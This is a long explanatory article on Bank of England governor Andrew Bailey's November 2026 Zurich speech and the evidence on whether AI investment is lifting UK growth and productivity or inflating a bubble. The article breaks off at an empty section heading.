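# Andrew Bailey's November 2026 speech on AI: gains for the UK economy and the risk of a bubble

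## The Zurich speech and the Bank of England's role

On 9 November 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, gave a public lecture, "Central Bank independence in today's world", at the University of Zurich. The Bank is the UK's central bank, which sets interest rates, issues banknotes, supervises banks and insurers, and monitors risks to the financial system. The lecture was mainly about the political standing of central banks, but Bailey's remarks on artificial intelligence made the headlines. He said that investment in AI was helping the UK economy hold up better than expected, that investors might be overestimating how much AI will earn or how soon, and that the most advanced AI models had increased the threat of cyber-attacks.

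The Swiss Institute of International Studies (SIAF), which runs a lecture series at the university, hosted the speech. Its announcement, *Andrew Bailey*, billed a talk on what "the challenges of the current environment" mean for central banks and did not mention AI. Bailey, born in 1959, joined the Bank in 1985 and has worked there for most of the time since. His posts included Chief Cashier and head of the Special Resolution Unit, which dealt with failing banks. From 2016 he ran the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and he became governor in March 2020.

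### A speech about independence

Central bank independence means that elected politicians set a central bank's goals, while officials whom ministers cannot overrule decide how to meet them. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and since 1997 the Bank has set the interest rate. *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step* (2026), published by OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, gives the usual justification. Governments are tempted to stimulate the economy too much, or to let inflation reduce the real value of their debts. Handing the interest-rate decision to somebody else makes a government's promise of low inflation believable, because the government can no longer break it when convenient.

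Zurich was Bailey's third speech of the year on central bank independence. In April, at Columbia University, Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, traced the modern concept to the high inflation of the 1970s and called it incomplete. OMFIF interpreted that speech as a shift from a narrow focus on inflation to a defence of money itself. In September, Bailey (2026), in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, said central banks exist to protect two public goods, stable money and a resilient financial system. The second matters most for the AI remarks, because a governor whose independence covered only inflation would have little justification for discussing the price of technology shares.

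Central bank independence was also a current political issue. In January Bailey had joined other central bank heads in backing the US Federal Reserve against threats to its independence, and RTÉ's *Populism threatens work of international agencies* quotes him as saying that the "rise of so-called populism" was making the work of international bodies harder. Isabel Schnabel, who sits on the executive board of the European Central Bank, went further in a London speech in May, *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (Schnabel, 2026). She said that independence was at risk and pointed to Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell's public complaint of "legal attacks" on the Fed.

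The fullest press account of the Zurich lecture is EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Bailey argued that memories of the financial crisis were fading, adding to the pressure to relax financial rules. He conceded that Britain's rules were imperfect, but said post-crisis reforms had helped the system withstand recent shocks. He also said that decisions about protecting the financial system attract louder lobbying, from more clearly defined interests, than decisions about interest rates do. That seems right, because a change in interest rates affects nearly everybody a little, while a rule on how much capital banks must hold affects a few firms a great deal, and those firms can afford lobbyists.

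That point extends easily to AI, though this is an inference that EconoTimes does not attribute to Bailey. During a boom, a warning about share prices is unwelcome to everyone making money from them, and an official whom ministers could dismiss for giving one would probably keep quiet.

### Who does what at the Bank

Bailey chairs three bodies with an interest in AI, and each has a different reason for it.

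The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. For the MPC, the main question about AI is whether it changes how fast the economy can grow before inflation rises. If productivity (output per hour worked) rises faster, firms can pay higher wages without raising prices, and the committee can tolerate faster growth. The MPC also has to judge what kind of shock it is facing. Bailey (2021) discussed this difficulty in *Modern challenges for the modern central bank*, well before the AI boom.

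The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. Parliament created it after the crisis of 2007–09, in which supervisors who had checked banks one at a time missed the danger that had built up between them. A Bank of England lecture published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2016) describes the committee's task in terms of self-reinforcing financial cycles, which, if nobody checks them, "often end in tears" for the whole economy as well as for investors. Rising prices make borrowers look safer, so lenders lend more, and the new money pushes prices up again. The lecture concentrated on UK homes and commercial buildings, but the mechanism would work just as well with data centres.

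The third body, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), monitors the global financial system for the G20, the group of large economies. It has no legal power over its members and works by agreeing standards and publishing its findings. It is interested in AI because American companies dominate the boom while investors and banks everywhere have money in it.

None of these bodies has a target for share prices, but the FPC is concerned that a sharp fall could cause losses for lenders, force funds to sell other assets quickly to raise cash, and make it harder for companies to borrow. Cyber-attacks fall within its remit for a similar reason. If an attack stops a large bank from making payments, customers are affected much as if the bank had failed while the attack lasts, because salaries do not arrive and house purchases fall through. The Bank also has a direct stake in this because it runs the system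 through which British banks settle what they owe each other.

### Bubble, correction and financial stability

People use these terms loosely, and a good deal of the argument about the speech depends on keeping them apart.

An *asset-price bubble* exists when expectations that later fail hold prices well above what the assets' future earnings can justify. Bubbles are hard to identify because nobody can observe future earnings. In a standard textbook formula, a share is worth D / (r − g), where D is next year's dividend, g is the yearly rate at which dividends then grow for ever, and r is the yearly return investors require. If investors require 8%, the share is worth about 33 times next year's dividend with growth of 5%, and 25 times with growth of 4%. Two sensible people who disagree by one percentage point about growth would therefore disagree by a third about the right price, and one may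 see a bubble where the other sees fair value. This example supports Bailey's remark in Zurich that "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science".

A *correction* is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent high. An index that falls from a peak of 5,000 to 4,500 has had a correction, whether or not shares were overpriced at the peak. Corrections can happen without a bubble, and a bubble can keep growing after a correction.

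*Financial stability* is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through a shock, even when prices fall sharply. US technology shares lost most of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the big banks kept operating. In 2008, losses on mortgages, many of them held with borrowed money, nearly brought down the banking system. Whether a large bubble causes a financial crisis when it bursts depends on who holds the losses and how much of the money was borrowed.

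The definition also helps to identify which risks are relevant. In an earlier speech, *Today's challenges in Financial Stability*, Bailey (2024) complained that the risks in this field "can take on a laundry list character", which encourages listeners to pick whichever one they like. The Zurich speech covers the seemingly unrelated risks of share prices and cyber-attacks because either could interrupt services on which the rest of the economy depends.

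### What Bailey said about AI, and what he left out

According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), Bailey said that AI investment helped to explain why UK activity had held up, and he gave business services (what firms sell mainly to other firms, such as consulting, software and legal work) as one area where this was happening. He also said that AI, digital technology and robotics could raise productivity growth in the future, and with it the rate at which many economies can grow sustainably.

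He contrasted that second prospect with the wars in Europe and the Middle East. Economists call both supply shocks, meaning events that change how much an economy can produce. A war that cuts off oil or closes a shipping route is a bad supply shock. It raises production costs, so prices rise and output falls. The MPC has no comfortable response, because higher interest rates would restrain prices but reduce output further. AI might be a good supply shock, which would lower prices and raise output, an appealing prospect for a central banker who has spent years dealing with bad ones.

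There is a serious objection about timing. *转型中的央行* ("Central banks in transition"; 亓, 2026), a report from an October conference for the Chinese outlet Yicai, quotes Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, as arguing that the expansion of AI raises demand before it raises supply. It requires builders, chips and electricity now, while the extra output comes later, if at all, so in the meantime AI adds to inflation. Kohn gave this as one reason for the Fed's move towards tighter policy. His point does not contradict Bailey's hope for the long run, but it separates today's boost to activity from any later productivity gains. The investment behind that boost is mostly extra spending, which would support activity even if AI never made anybody more productive.

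Bailey said investors could be disappointed if returns fell short or came late, or if the public lost trust in AI. He also doubted that every competing AI company could be a winner, although some prices might imply it. Cyber-attacks were another risk. He called for more testing of AI models before and after release and for better reporting of incidents, and he said that "AI will succeed as a tool of humans". His main theme was that a central bank's legitimacy depends on serving and answering to the whole population, and he thought AI's commercial success depended on public confidence too.

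Bailey did not estimate how much AI investment was taking place in Britain or how much it added to growth, so his claim about resilience is unquantified. He described ways in which the boom could go wrong, but did not say that a bubble had formed or forecast a crash. His deputy Sarah Breeden had been blunter earlier in the year. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* reports that she told the BBC to expect "an adjustment at some point" in markets, and that Bailey said her comments did not surprise him. He did not repeat them in Zurich.

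The headlines left out some of Bailey's qualifications. EconoTimes published two stories on the lecture within half an hour that evening. In the first headline, Bailey saw AI "Aiding UK Activity" and flagged "Valuation Risks". In the second, he said that AI investment "poses risks to financial stability". The next morning, Investment Week's *BoE's Bailey* (2026) was headlined "AI investment already helping UK economy". All three headlines are accurate, but somebody who saw only the second would take Bailey for a pessimist, and somebody who saw only the third would take him for an enthusiast. The second also leaves out the condition that the risks arise if markets overvalue returns, profits arrive late or trust weakens, though EconoTimes included it in the line below. Investment Week's headline doesn't mention that Bailey gave no figure for the help. The first EconoTimes headline is the fairest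 because it covers both the gains and the risks.

### Earlier statements in 2026

Little of this was new, as Bailey had been talking about AI since at least the spring, often in more colourful language. In the list below, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

- **21 May:** Bailey spoke at the Cutlers' Feast in Sheffield under the title "Can AI make cutlery?", as the Bank of England's *Speeches* records.
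- **31 August:** He told the G20 that frontier AI's risks "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*.
- **15 September:** He called the latest advances an "OMG moment" and highlighted the threat of financial crime, as Hunt and Koopman (2026), in *Andrew Bailey*, reported.
- **30 September:** He wanted a "kill switch" for AI, wrote Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, and rigorous testing of frontier models, wrote Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*.
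- **1 October:** "Not everybody always wins", he said of the AI boom, in remarks reported by Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*.
- **16 October:** He found the UK economy more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment, according to Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026).

Bailey was already worried about share prices at the end of August, when TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* covered his concern that concentrated and intertwined investments could lead to a correction. The encouraging remark about the British economy came later. Among the autumn statements listed here, it appears only in the one from mid-October, less than four weeks before the Zurich speech.

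## The case that AI investment is lifting the UK economy

Bailey had already mentioned the UK economy's resilience alongside signs of AI investment in mid-October, around the time of the autumn meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He was speaking at the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other large financial firms. Central Banking reported that he also saw little evidence of second-round inflation, in which higher energy prices lead workers to seek higher pay and firms to raise other prices. In Zurich, he said AI investment partly explained the economy's resilience.

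Bailey was comparing activity with expectations, so his claim has to be that AI investment helps explain why forecasters were too gloomy. For that to be true, growth must have beaten the forecasts, and AI spending must have been larger than forecasters had allowed for. The weaker claim, that AI investment added something to growth in 2026, is true of almost any kind of spending that went up.

### Growth against the forecasts

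Growth beat the forecasts by a wide margin. In February the Bank expected the economy to grow by 0.9% in 2026, according to GB News' *Bank of England cuts UK growth outlook to 0.9 per cent*. Then the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, which should have slowed growth. The OECD, a research body of mostly rich countries, also forecast 0.9% after taking the energy shock into account.

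Three days after the Zurich speech, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the country produces) grew by 0.7% in July to September, after 0.5% in the previous quarter (*GDP first quarterly estimate, UK*, 2026). GDP was 1.9% higher than a year earlier. *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter* (Young, 2026) described the quarterly growth as the fastest in over two years. Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce said GDP had last grown by at least 0.5% for three quarters in a row during the pandemic recovery of 2021–22 (Xinhua, *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3*, 2026). Population growth explains little of the latest rise, because GDP per head also rose by 0.7%.

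The 0.9% forecast compares the whole of 2026 with the whole of 2025, while the 1.9% compares one quarter with the same quarter a year before. Even so, after three good quarters, only a severe slump at the end of the year would bring growth for 2026 down to 0.9%.

The economy also surprised the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which in July had expected economic weakness to stop higher energy costs from spreading to other prices. By November, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), activity had been "more resilient than expected" and the labour market showed signs of stabilising.

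Since 2000 the ONS has revised its first estimate of quarterly GDP growth by an average of 0.27 percentage points, up or down, by the time it publishes a final figure three years later. The 0.7% estimate could therefore easily become 0.4% or 1.0%. Upward revisions have slightly outweighed downward ones, so there is little reason to expect a lower figure. Growth did slow after the first month of the quarter, from 0.4% in July to zero in August and 0.2% in September.

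### Signs of AI in the figures

Output in computer programming and consultancy, an industry that includes many AI companies, rose by 3.8% in the first quarter and 3.7% in the second, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy’s performance* (2026). It rose by another 4.4% in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026). Together those increases come to about 12% in nine months, while the UK economy as a whole normally grows by 1% or 2% a year. Grant Fitzner, the ONS's chief economist, said there was continuing evidence that businesses linked to AI had helped growth.

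Bailey's example, business services, fits this pattern. Services as a whole grew by 0.9% in the third quarter, mainly because of services sold to other businesses. Production rose by only 0.1% and construction shrank by 0.7%. In the second quarter the information and communications sector, which includes programming, accounted for almost half of all growth, more than any other industry.

Spending on equipment was also strong, at least until the summer. BNN Bloomberg reported that spending on plant and machinery reached £22.1bn in the second quarter, very close to the record that tax breaks had produced in early 2022. An ONS spokesperson attributed this to computer hardware and government purchases of weapons, though the weapons purchases have no obvious connection with Bailey's argument. Andrew Wishart, an economist at the bank Berenberg, thought the jump in technology investment suggested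 that firms were building computing power for AI. British manufacturers' output of computers, electronics and optical goods was 10.7% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth of any of the 13 branches of manufacturing.

The third-quarter figures support Bailey's case less well. Business investment rose by only 0.4%, according to Financial News' *UK business investment rises 0.4% in third quarter, slowing from 1.8%* (2026), although it was 3.0% higher than a year earlier.

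| Change on the previous quarter | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Computer programming and consultancy output | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Business investment | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Programming output grew faster while business investment slowed, which is odd if AI investment by British firms was driving the programmers' work. The mismatch may be due partly to how statisticians count technology spending and partly to who was paying the programmers.

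### How much of the growth was AI?

In their headlines, some news outlets credited AI with the growth on the day of the GDP release, including Euronews in *UK economy grows 0.7% in third quarter as AI demand lifts output* (2026). But the ONS could not isolate the precise effect of AI and cloud computing on companies' turnover, according to EconoTimes. Car leasing, property management, accountancy, employment agencies and car dealerships also contributed, and AI probably doesn't explain the growth in car dealerships.

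The best evidence for Bailey's claim is the Bank's own estimate, published four days before he spoke. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a technology consultant's commentary on the November *Monetary Policy Report*, cites the Bank's finding that new AI activity accounted for just under a fifth of UK growth since the start of 2026. *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026), a weaker source because it is an AI-written blog, adds that the Bank first adjusted for the longer-run growth of technology activity. If so, the estimate already answers the objection that British software companies were growing quickly long before the present boom. The adjustment would also help explain why the Bank's figure is so much smaller than the "almost half" of growth that came from the whole information and communications sector in the second quarter.

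By a rough calculation, new AI activity could account for about a third of the amount by which growth beat the February forecast. The economy grew by at least 0.5% in the first quarter, 0.5% in the second and 0.7% in the third, or at least 1.7% in total. The forecast of 0.9% for the year implied growth of 0.2% or 0.3% a quarter, or about 0.8% over three quarters, so the economy beat it by roughly 0.9 percentage points. Just under a fifth of the 1.7%, the share attributed to new AI activity, is about 0.3 points.

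That third is probably an overestimate. The calculation assumes that the forecasters had allowed for no new AI activity, and that the people working on AI would otherwise have produced nothing. It also applies the Bank's share to the third quarter, for which the ONS had not yet published GDP when the Bank calculated it. Bailey said only that AI was part of the reason, and even half as much would justify that, though it would not justify calling AI the main reason.

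### How £100m of AI spending enters GDP

One way to measure GDP is to add up what people spend:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household spending, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms include spending on things made abroad.

Suppose a British firm spends £100m on AI equipment, with £70m going on servers and chips from abroad and £30m to British suppliers for cabling, cooling and installation. Investment rises by £100m and imports rise by £70m, so GDP rises directly by only £30m, even though a headline could accurately report £100m of AI investment. If the firm had imported everything, the direct gain would have been zero.

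The final effect may be larger or smaller than £30m. The electricians who installed the equipment spend their wages, which supports other businesses. But if electricians are scarce, the firm may have pulled them away from building homes, in which case part of the £30m replaces other output.

Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth, because growth is the change in GDP. If the firm spends another £100m in the same way next year, investment again contributes £30m to the level of GDP but nothing to growth. If the firm then stops spending, the £30m disappears and growth is lower than it would otherwise have been. This is why the slowdown in business investment growth from 1.8% to 0.4% matters, even though investment was still rising.

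How statisticians treat software depends on how a firm obtains it. If a company pays a British developer £10m for software to use for several years, they count the software as a long-lived asset, like a machine. Investment rises by £10m, and GDP rises by the same amount less the value of any foreign inputs the developer used. The same applies when a company's own staff write the software.

If the company instead rents £10m of AI computing from a cloud provider, the fee counts as a running cost, like electricity. The provider's output rises by £10m, but the customer's costs rise by the same amount, so GDP is unchanged until the customer sells more or saves money elsewhere. If the provider serves the customer from a data centre abroad, the fee is an import, and British GDP falls by £10m until the customer gets some benefit from the service. The spending on servers is then recorded as investment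 in another country's accounts.

This matters because firms rent much of the AI they use. A law firm could move half its research onto a cloud-based AI model without adding to recorded UK investment. Recorded investment can also rise sharply while few British firms use AI, if a cloud company builds a data centre in Britain and rents it to customers abroad.

The accounting may also explain the puzzle in the table. British programmers and AI researchers can work for foreign clients, including American technology companies with offices in London. When an American parent company pays its British subsidiary for research, Britain records an export of services, so programming output rises but British business investment does not. The worldwide AI boom may therefore be helping British business services partly through exports, in which case "AI investment" would be a slightly misleading name for what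 Bailey was describing. This is a conjecture, but it could be checked against trade figures.

### How much of Britain's investment is AI?

In *AI and growth* (2026), the economist Tera Allas looks carefully for signs of AI in the investment figures. Allas finds that investment has recovered, with business investment growing by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5% a year in the two years before. Investment across the whole economy averaged 18.8% of GDP over the last two years, almost the same as the 18.6% of 2014–19, so the recovery has not amounted to a boom.

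The official data have no category for AI, so Allas used a finer breakdown that runs to the end of 2025. It divides investment into 620 combinations of 62 industries and 10 types of asset. She excluded housing and labelled each combination "probably", "possibly" or "unlikely", according to how likely it was to be related to AI. For example, computer hardware bought by a data-services company is "probably", a retailer's software is "possibly" and a delivery van is "unlikely".

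| Allas's category | Yearly growth, 2022–25 | Share of the rise in investment, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably AI-related | 13.7% | about 13% |
| Possibly AI-related | 6.4% | about two thirds |
| Unlikely to be AI-related | 0.6% | the remainder |

The growth rates appear to support Bailey, because the closer an investment is to AI, the faster it has grown. The "probably" group had grown by only 1.7% a year between 2019 and 2022. But in 2025 that group was still only 2.6% of all investment excluding housing. AI might have accounted for about an eighth of the increase in investment, or for well over half, depending on how much of the "possibly" group it explains. The share could even be lower than an eighth, because the "probably" group also includes ordinary computing. Allas concludes that it is too early to call AI a major driver of the recovery.

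Her breakdown stops before 2026, the year Bailey was talking about, and before the programming surge and the jump in hardware spending. The later figures support him more, but they don't separate AI from other technology either.

### Data centres: announcements and spending

The fastest-growing part of the "possibly" group in Allas's breakdown is non-residential building by computing and data-services firms, which may include data centres. Data centres are the most visible form of AI investment and the one with the biggest published sums, but those sums can include more than capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers). In September 2025, Microsoft said it would spend $30bn in Britain from 2025 to 2028, but only half of that was capital expenditure. The same month, Google announced £5bn over two years, which covered research and engineering as well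 as capital expenditure.

Spread over four years, Microsoft's $15bn of capital expenditure comes to roughly £0.7bn a quarter. Even if none of it went on buildings, that would be about 3% of the £22.1bn spent on plant and machinery across the UK in the second quarter of 2026. That is a lot for one company, but it will not transform national investment by itself. Most of the chips will also come from abroad.

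Announcing an investment adds nothing to GDP. The national accounts record investment when builders do the work or a buyer takes ownership of equipment, and a data centre needs land, planning permission and a grid connection before much of either can happen. Companies can also delay or cancel projects, or include some spending they had already planned in a new total. Adding up announced investments and comparing the result with GDP would therefore be misleading.

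Large American technology companies pay for much of the planned building, either directly or by renting. For example, Nscale planned to build an AI computing centre at Loughton in Essex that Microsoft would use. Nscale is a British neocloud, a newer company that rents out AI computing power and often borrows heavily to build it. The government also pays for some computing. In June 2025 it committed up to £750m to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

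GDP counts production within the country's borders, so it makes no difference to GDP whether the owner is British or American. Ownership does affect who benefits. If an American company owns a data centre in Essex, the wages and local taxes stay in Britain, but the profits belong to the company's shareholders.

Construction output fell by 0.7% in the third quarter. If data-centre building were already large enough to lift the whole economy, it would probably have shown up in that figure, so the fall suggests that Bailey was right to point to business services instead. There could still be a boom in data centres, because a fall in housebuilding or other work could hide it, and the equipment inside a data centre usually costs far more than the building.

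### Spending now and capacity later

So far the evidence is nearly all about demand. Investment can also increase supply, but only once the new equipment is doing something useful.

If the firm's £100m of equipment lets it produce an extra £20m of services a year, after costs, GDP is £20m higher every year for as long as the equipment lasts, with no further purchases. If the equipment sits idle, there is no extra output. In both cases GDP rose by the same £30m in the year of the purchase. Nobody could tell the good investment from the useless one by looking only at that year's figures, so the strong growth of 2026 is very weak evidence that AI has raised Britain's capacity.

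In a passage that Heaton quotes, the Bank also attributes AI's estimated contribution mostly to "the upstream development and implementation of AI technologies", meaning building and installing AI, rather than to wider gains among the firms that adopt it. The Bank has found only a modest effect on productivity so far.

The MPC's interest-rate decision in November fits this interpretation. The committee treated stronger growth as a reason to worry about inflation, which it would not have been if AI had been raising supply as fast as demand. The Bank of England said the stronger activity data added "to the case for modestly tighter monetary policy", because firms can pass on higher energy costs more easily when customers are spending. Inflation was 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. Eight of the nine members voted to raise the Bank's interest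 rate by a quarter of a point, to 4%, and the ninth wanted an increase of half a point.

The increase was mainly due to energy prices, not AI. But if AI investment helped keep the economy strong, it also added a little to the case for making mortgages and business loans more expensive. According to Hermes, the Bank's report found that demand for AI products such as memory chips has raised export prices in China and other advanced Asian economies, which makes British imports more expensive. Both effects are consistent with Donald Kohn's argument that AI adds to demand, and so to inflation, before it adds to supply.

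The demand is also narrow. Morrison warned of "an emerging two-speed economy", in which investment by a few larger firms and sectors drives growth while most smaller firms have stopped investing. In the same Xinhua report, Alpesh Paleja of the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, said activity was more subdued outside information, communications and professional services. This is what one would expect if AI were helping in the way Bailey described, but it also makes the economy's resilience depend on a few companies continuing to spend.

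### What would show Bailey right or wrong

The ONS is due to publish its next GDP and business investment figures on 22 December. Bailey's case would look stronger if revisions raised business investment in the third quarter, particularly in computer hardware and software. It would lose its best support if revisions removed much of the growth in programming. Headline GDP will be weak evidence for or against his case, because it could rise for many reasons unrelated to AI.

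Trade figures would be more informative. If imports of servers and chips rose by nearly as much as investment in them, the direct gain to Britain was small, as in the £100m example. If exports of computer services rose sharply, foreign AI spending probably lifted business services more than British investment did.

The ONS has published a method for measuring AI through a thematic account, a supplement that gathers AI activity from across the national accounts. Without such an account, the large "possibly" group in Allas's analysis will remain guesswork, even when the detailed figures for 2026 arrive.

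If AI has increased supply, output per hour at firms that buy AI, such as law firms, accountants and retailers, should rise faster than before, and faster than at similar firms that use little AI. Growth would be especially informative if AI spending levelled off. If growth then fell back, the boost of 2026 will have come mostly from the spending itself. If growth stayed high without pushing up inflation, there would be much stronger support than there is now for Bailey's hope that AI will expand the economy's capacity.

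## Doubts about the size of the gain

Sceptics about the British gains mostly accept that AI spending is rising. They doubt that the spending has yet made many firms more productive, and they think other causes explain much of this year's growth.

Few doubters dismiss AI altogether. The economist Tera Allas thinks it is too early to call AI a major driver of Britain's investment recovery. Four days before Bailey spoke in Zurich, his staff reported evidence of only a "modest" AI-driven rise in productivity growth. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, is more pessimistic, though his figures are for the US. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that the world would be lucky if AI matched even the short burst of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year.

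### Other reasons for the strong growth

In its November report the Bank of England gave several reasons for the economy's resilience besides AI. World growth was stronger than expected, which helped exporters. The drag from the interest-rate rises of 2021–23 may have faded sooner than forecasters assumed. Households also saved less, and the Bank expects the saving ratio, the share of income that households do not spend, to fall by a little over two percentage points during 2026. Household income is roughly two thirds of GDP, so that fall would mean extra spending of more than 1% of GDP, several times the 0.3 points or so that new AI activity had added by September. Some of that spending goes on imports, and some only makes up for squeezed incomes, but it is still large compared with AI's contribution.

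The Bank's estimate that new AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of growth also depends on a rough proxy. Its staff added up the output of publishing, computer programming and consultancy, and information services. After the adjustment for longer-run growth, they treated what remained as AI. Publishing is included because some of its companies develop AI software, but others publish novels. If banks all replaced their payment software in the same year, the proxy would count the extra work as AI. It would miss the work of an insurer's own AI team, because insurance is a different industry. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

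The explanation from world growth also partly overlaps with the one from AI. The Bank attributes some of that growth to AI investment in America and exports of AI products from Asia, so AI may have helped Britain indirectly.

### The new productivity figures

Until this autumn, sceptics could point out that British output per hour had hardly grown for years. That argument relied on bad data.

The ONS used to take hours worked from the Labour Force Survey. People on holiday are less likely to answer, and statisticians filled the gaps using earlier replies, so the figures could count someone on holiday as working. The error probably grew as fewer people answered the survey. The old data implied that British workers were taking less leave than the law guarantees them. Overstating the hours worked made output per hour look too low.

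On 17 November the ONS changed its headline measure of productivity to one that combines several surveys and administrative records and adjusts hours for leave. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) and *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) give the comparisons by output per hour in the table below. The comparison by output per worker is from *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026), which uses payroll records and predates the new quarterly series.

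| Growth in productivity | Old survey method | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, yearly average, 2009–19 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Output per hour, 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| Output per worker, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 2.8% |

Productivity has been growing after all, but this gives only limited support to the case for gains from AI, because much of the newly found growth came before 2020, when hardly any firms had a chatbot that could draft a letter.

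The latest figures are good. In the third quarter of 2026 output per hour was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and output per worker was 2.0% higher, according to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026). The growth rate of output per hour is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours:

2.0% − (−0.5%) = 2.5%

A fifth of the improvement therefore came from people working fewer hours in total. More than half of the improvement came in a single quarter. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles show output per hour rising by 0.1%, 0.9%, 0.2% and then 1.3% over the last four quarters. Yearly growth was 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025, then about 1.6% in each of the next three quarters. An AI take-off in the latest 2.5% would not explain why productivity grew faster a year earlier. Yearly growth in output per worker stayed between 1.4% and 2.0% throughout, so it is probably the better guide for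 now.

### Why productivity picked up

The Bank considered three explanations for the pickup since early 2024, and it credits AI with only a modest part.

The main explanation is that firms stopped hoarding workers. In 2022 and 2023 staff were hard to find, so many firms kept more people than they needed. A firm with 11 employees doing the work of 10 can meet a 10% rise in sales without hiring anyone, which raises output per worker by 10% without any new technology. The firm can only do this once, and some businesses have told the Bank that they have already cut staff numbers as far as they can.

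Rising labour costs are another cause. Increases in the minimum wage and in employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages, have made low-paid workers more expensive. If 80 out of 100 workers produce £50 an hour and the other 20 produce £20, the average is £44. If five of the lower-paid workers then lose their jobs, the average rises by 2.9% to about £45.30, even though none of the remaining workers produces more and total output has fallen by 2.3%.

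Under both explanations, productivity should rise in industries that make little use of AI. The Bank of England found that it had risen in shops, hotels and restaurants, where employment growth had also fallen. Productivity growth has also picked up in information and communication, one of the industries most exposed to AI, but it is no higher than before the pandemic. Productivity growth also varies no more than usual between industries, whereas AI ought to have widened the differences because it is more useful to programmers than to waiters.

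This is decent evidence against AI as the main cause of the pickup, but weaker evidence against a small effect, since a tenth or two of a percentage point would be very hard to see in industry data.

Frey makes a similar adjustment for America. Headline US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder grew by only 0.2% over the year.

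### What firms report

The most direct British evidence comes from the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's survey of company executives. Firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years. The Bank converts this into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, roughly a tenth of recent growth in output per worker. It did not publish the number of replies to the AI questions, though the full panel usually gets about 2,000 a month.

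Half a per cent sounds tiny, but some well-known sceptics expected less. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimated the effect on the US economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by multiplying the share of work that AI would profitably take over within ten years by the average saving on that work:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

After three years, British firms already report about three quarters of the gain Acemoglu forecast for ten years. The comparison is loose, because he measured output relative to labour and capital together, but his forecast now looks too low.

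On average, the firms surveyed expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by about 0.9 percentage points over the next three years, more than four times its contribution so far. Managers may be good judges of what their firms are about to do with AI, or widespread sales pitches may have influenced their forecasts, and there is no way to determine which from the survey.

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed. In the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which includes very small firms, the share of businesses using AI rose from 9% in September 2023 to 23% two years later. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in Britain, America, Germany and Australia, found that about 70% of firms used it. Both surveys count a firm as a user even if only two employees use a chatbot occasionally. In the survey of executives, respondents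 used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on either productivity or employment over three years.

Managers' estimates are also a poor substitute for measuring what people produce. The Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024. Users said it saved them time, but the department's evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made them more productive. Checking the AI's output can also use up some of the time saved. Heaton gives the example of a tool that saves 30 minutes but creates 20 minutes of checking.

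Studies that do measure output are more encouraging:

- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The number of problems they solved per hour rose by 15% on average, and by more among the least experienced.
- Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, examined more than 12,000 European firms. Better firms tend to adopt AI sooner, so the study used adoption at similar American firms to isolate AI's own effect. It estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with larger gains at firms that also spent more on training.

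AI can clearly raise output in at least some jobs and firms. But customer support is unusually easy to measure and improve, and nobody has yet published a comparable result for British business services, the part of the economy Bailey singled out.

### Fewer new hires

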